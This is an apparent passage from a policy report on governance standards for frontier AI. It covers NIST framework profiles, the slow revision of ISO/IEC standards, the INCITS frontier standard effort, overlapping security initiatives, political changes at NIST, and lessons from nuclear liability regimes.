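A profile has to fit new guidance under headings that others wrote for another purpose. For instance, the AI RMF has no obvious subcategory for protecting model weights. A profile also depends on the parent framework's numbering. The Berkeley profile's nine priority steps refer to 11 subcategories, and NIST is now revising the text that contains them. If NIST merges or renumbers even a few, companies that filed their evidence under the old numbers will have to refile it.

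The shared structure of a general framework is probably worth the trouble of adapting it. An insurer who has reviewed one company's records under Measure 1.1 knows where to look in the next company's records. A separate standard would fit frontier work better, but a company that also sells ordinary AI products would have to run two risk management systems or translate between them.

A profile is also voluntary, like the framework it adapts. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that this matters less than people assume, because an American court could use NIST's guidance to judge whether a company took reasonable care. They cite the Generative AI Profile's advice to have a plan for halting a dangerous system. Many frontier developers did not appear to have one, so they conclude that these companies may already be in breach of their duty of care.

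The argument is plausible, but a lawsuit would be harder to win than it suggests, because a one-page plan might satisfy the advice and a victim would normally also have to show that a better plan would have prevented the harm. The factual claim is also dated, since OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some training in 2026.

### The pace of revision

ISO's five-year reviews cause part of the delay, and new documents also take years to write. ISO and the IEC published their AI terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989, in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT launched. An amendment to cover generative AI was still a draft three years later (ISO/IEC, 2025). In October 2024, ISO/IEC opened a ballot on TS 25568, a project to write guidance on the risks of generative AI.

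In a July list, ISO (2026) assigned new projects to development tracks of 24 or 36 months. A project that began the longer track in October 2024 would finish in October 2027, almost five years after ChatGPT's launch.

NIST has been no faster to update its general framework. The *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is supposed to be a "living document" that the agency reviews regularly, but the first revision is still in progress.

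Profiles can be published faster, though their updates may slow down. Version 1.0 of the Berkeley profile came out ten months after the AI RMF, but almost two years have passed since version 1.1.

Defenders of formal standards can reply that five years is only the interval between scheduled reviews, and that a committee can amend a standard sooner. Slow revision also does little harm to a rule that is unlikely to go out of date, such as the ISO 14971 requirement to check that each safeguard is in place. But a rule that names a particular set of hacking exercises becomes useless once every new model can solve them.

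A standards body can deal with this by putting the two kinds of rule in separate documents. The main text might require developers to test a model with the best tools a skilled user could attach, while an annex, revised twice a year, might list the tools and the hours of testing. Ziosi and colleagues note that the Frontier Model Forum and the UK's AI Security Institute already publish specific technical guidance that they can update easily.

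The drawback is that whoever edits the annex controls how strict the standard is. Cutting the required testing from 100 hours to 10 would look like a technical correction, and few people outside the field would notice.

### Standards written for frontier AI

Work on a formal standard for frontier AI has begun in the United States. *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a June notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), invites companies, officials, academics and civil society to help write a framework covering the whole risk management process. INCITS, an ANSI-accredited committee for information technology standards, is running the project, titled *Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI*. The notice gives advanced cyber and biological threats as examples of these risks.

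If INCITS finishes its standard, SB 53 would require large developers to describe how they approach it. The standard's scope will depend on how the committee interprets "unique". Help with biological weapons is clearly meant to be included. A narrow reading would exclude bias that spreads from one model to ten employers' hiring tools, because it is an existing harm on a larger scale.

The international projects are broader and focus less on catastrophic risk. TS 25568 would cover generative AI in general, not just the most capable models. BIS's *New Work Item Proposal*, an ISO/IEC form on the website of India's national standards body, states that no standard defined who is responsible for which risks of generative AI, and that it is inefficient to make people responsible for a stage they cannot control. This gap also matters to frontier developers, and the Berkeley profile's division of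 tasks along the supply chain is one way to address it.

Singapore has proposed another standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarks and red-teaming for generative AI. More than 35 national bodies, including those of the United States and China, attended the April meeting that considered it, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). Agreement among so many countries would give the standard unusual legitimacy, and a common red-teaming method would make developers' results much easier to compare, though it would not establish which results are too dangerous.

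Independent groups can publish sooner because they don't need a ballot. Two free-standing proposals appeared in 2025. Campos and colleagues wrote *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a Chinese research institute that also trains models, published its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with the AI safety organisation Concordia AI. The Shanghai framework sets red lines for intolerable outcomes and yellow lines as early warnings, much like a capability threshold with a safety margin.

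The Shanghai proposal could be most useful in China, where the Future of Life Institute found that several developers had not published a safety framework. Like the proposal by Campos and colleagues, it has no force unless a developer adopts it or a government refers to it. The groups writing these documents have at least some contact, since Brian Tse of Concordia AI and several people who wrote the Berkeley profile and the Campos proposal worked together on *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*.

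### The count of 18 initiatives

As specialised documents multiply, they may duplicate or contradict each other. Ziosi and colleagues warn that parallel efforts could leave people unsure which guidance applies in which context. By September 2026, 18 uncoordinated initiatives were in circulation, which seems to confirm the problem.

The count comes from Zenity (2026), a company that sells security for AI agents, and covers only AI security. Zenity mapped 18 efforts and found that at least six such efforts had started between April and August 2026. Only six of the 18 are in its category for shared frameworks, benchmarks and controls. The others include government programmes, open-source tools and groups that share information about attacks. Zenity saw no coordination among most of the seven efforts that deal with AI agents, but did not make that claim about all 18. Only two or three covered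 catastrophic risk.

The figure is therefore poor evidence that frontier developers face too many standards for catastrophic risk. It is better evidence that separate groups could settle on incompatible ways for an AI agent to prove its identity. An agent with one kind of credential may then be unable to log in to a system that expects another, whereas a company with two different deadlines for reporting an incident can meet both by working to the earlier one.

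Willing (2026), in *AI Cybersecurity Needs Collective Defense, But Multiplying Alliances Risk Confusing Enterprise Buyers*, accepts that no single company or industry group can keep pace with AI-driven attacks, but reports that the growing number of alliances makes it hard for business customers to tell which ones matter to them. The retailer might have to choose between two suppliers in different alliances, with no easy way to compare what membership requires.

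A common index would help. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* is a database of more than 2,200 measures from 47 frameworks, sorted by who should act, when, and against which risk. Developers can use it to see where several frameworks call for the same measure in different words, but not to resolve real disagreements, such as whether to publish a model's weights. Zenity likewise recommends a shared registry or a small coordinating body, and sees no need to merge the initiatives.

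### Company experts as authors

Many of the people who know how to test or contain a frontier model work for the companies that a detailed standard would bind. Zenity found that Google and Microsoft each take part in ten of the 18 efforts it covered, and Anthropic in eight. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, publicly supports the INCITS project. ANSI announced that he would moderate a July discussion of the subject with experts from Microsoft, NIST and the Berkeley centre behind the profile.

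A company's experts have a reason to write rules that match what their employer already does. If a red team normally spends 50 hours on a model, its leader may sincerely argue that 50 hours is enough. Large companies can also support requirements that smaller rivals could not afford. But a committee without these experts could easily write rules that don't work, because outsiders rarely see how a training run goes wrong.

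Aviation has a workable way of dividing the work of setting safety standards between industry and government. An industry committee wrote DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, and the Federal Aviation Administration accepts it as one way to meet the agency's safety requirements. Company experts could similarly write the test methods for frontier AI, while a public body decides which results should stop a release.

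### Political pressure on NIST

An official framework also depends on the government of the day. Three recent changes at NIST had very different effects.

In July 2025 the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI RMF, but the guidance that companies use has not yet changed. If NIST carries out the instruction, it will have to rewrite Govern 3, one of the framework's 19 categories, which covers workforce diversity and inclusion. None of the 11 subcategories that the Berkeley profile prioritizes belongs to Govern 3. But the profile lists large quantities of false images and text among the possible causes of severe harm, and that warning would have less support if the AI RMF no longer mentioned misinformation.

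In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center kept its work on cyber, biological and chemical dangers, while the department put more emphasis on national security, American competitiveness and assessing foreign models. Work on catastrophic misuse therefore changed less in practice than the removal of "safety" from the name suggests. The institute's draft guidance on misuse is still unfinished, though the renaming may not be the reason.

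The order of September 2026 changed the least in substance. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes it as replacing the term "artificial intelligence". The NIST group responsible for the AI RMF still describes a "risk-based approach" to the technology on its web page, *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program*, though one heading there now uses "AI" and the sentence under it uses "SI". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some other agencies also still use the old term.

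The main drawback of the new term is that it splits a shared vocabulary. ISO, INCITS and the EU still use "AI", so a company that works with all of them has to keep track of two terms for the same technology.

Some political influence on a framework is legitimate, because an elected government has a better claim than a university or a company to decide which harms matter most. But users build the framework into contracts, software and training, and then have to follow changes that may be reversed after the next election. A law can protect them by referring to the version published on a particular date, but that version will go out of date.

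### Six additions from nuclear power

Kierans and colleagues would keep the AI RMF and strengthen it with lessons from the nuclear industry. They draw on a study by Juraku and Sugawara of Japanese nuclear governance before the Fukushima disaster of 2011. Staff could comply with formal procedures while "strategic overlooking" kept uncomfortable knowledge out of decisions. Kierans and colleagues propose six additions to the next version of the AI RMF:

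1. processes for recording how people engage with safety problems, beyond mere compliance;
2. guidance on avoiding strategic overlooking;
3. roles and procedures that prevent too much reliance on automated decisions about risk;
4. detailed templates for governance that shows an organisation is learning;
5. open records of how the organisation traded one risk against another, and why;
6. requirements to include varied expertise and the views of the people affected.

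All six transfer well because they concern how people in an organisation behave. A manager who wants to launch on time can ignore a worrying test result as easily as a worrying report on a sea wall. The third addition has become more relevant since 2025, now that Anthropic's risk report includes Claude's review of an argument about Claude. The fifth would give outsiders something specific to examine when a company accepts more risk because it expects larger benefits.

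The fifth and sixth would be requirements, which fit awkwardly in a voluntary framework. The sixth could also conflict with the White House's instruction on diversity if officials read it broadly. None of the six would set a limit on risk or provide a better test of a model, so they would improve the governance half of the AI RMF without closing its hardest gap.

The analogy is weaker for machines than for people. A reactor stays in one place and engineers know most of the ways it can fail, whereas thieves can copy a model's weights and a model can develop abilities its developer did not plan. Kierans and colleagues compare AI only with civilian nuclear power stations, not nuclear weapons, which avoids one common objection. They also accept that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear than those of a nuclear accident.

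Their liability proposal depends most on the comparison with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what American nuclear operators must pay after an accident, as part of a system meant to compensate victims quickly. Kierans and colleagues want a federal body to certify AI companies that follow rigorous safety practices, and to cap the liability of those that qualify. A cap would give companies a strong reason to adopt the practices, even if certification stayed voluntary.

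A liability cap would also weaken developers' reason to avoid a disaster. Suppose the developer worth $200 billion has a new model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $20 trillion in damage. Without a cap, it can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected loss is $200 million. A $20 billion cap would reduce that to $20 million and cover only 0.1% of the damage. Granting a cap in exchange for a certificate makes sense if the certificate reliably means that the risk is much lower. Nuclear regulators can license and inspect a plant against detailed technical rules, but nobody can yet certify a frontier model with similar confidence, so a cap should wait until the tests are much better.

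Another nuclear rule is easier to adopt now. An operator remains liable for harm that a third party causes if the operator's security was inadequate. Applied to AI, this rule would make a developer liable for an attack that used stolen model weights if the developer had failed to secure them properly.

Aviation and medicine offer narrower lessons. Under DO-178C, engineers document aircraft software so that an auditor can trace it throughout its life. A frontier developer could do the same for the software that monitors and confines a model, but not for the model itself, because nobody specifies in advance what each weight should do. Kierans and colleagues point out that an injured patient may be unable to show whether a doctor's mistake or a faulty AI system caused the harm, even though the doctor reviewed the system's advice. A court would have even less evidence in a case involving an agent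 that acts for hours without a supervisor, unless the developer had kept records of how it trained and tested the model.
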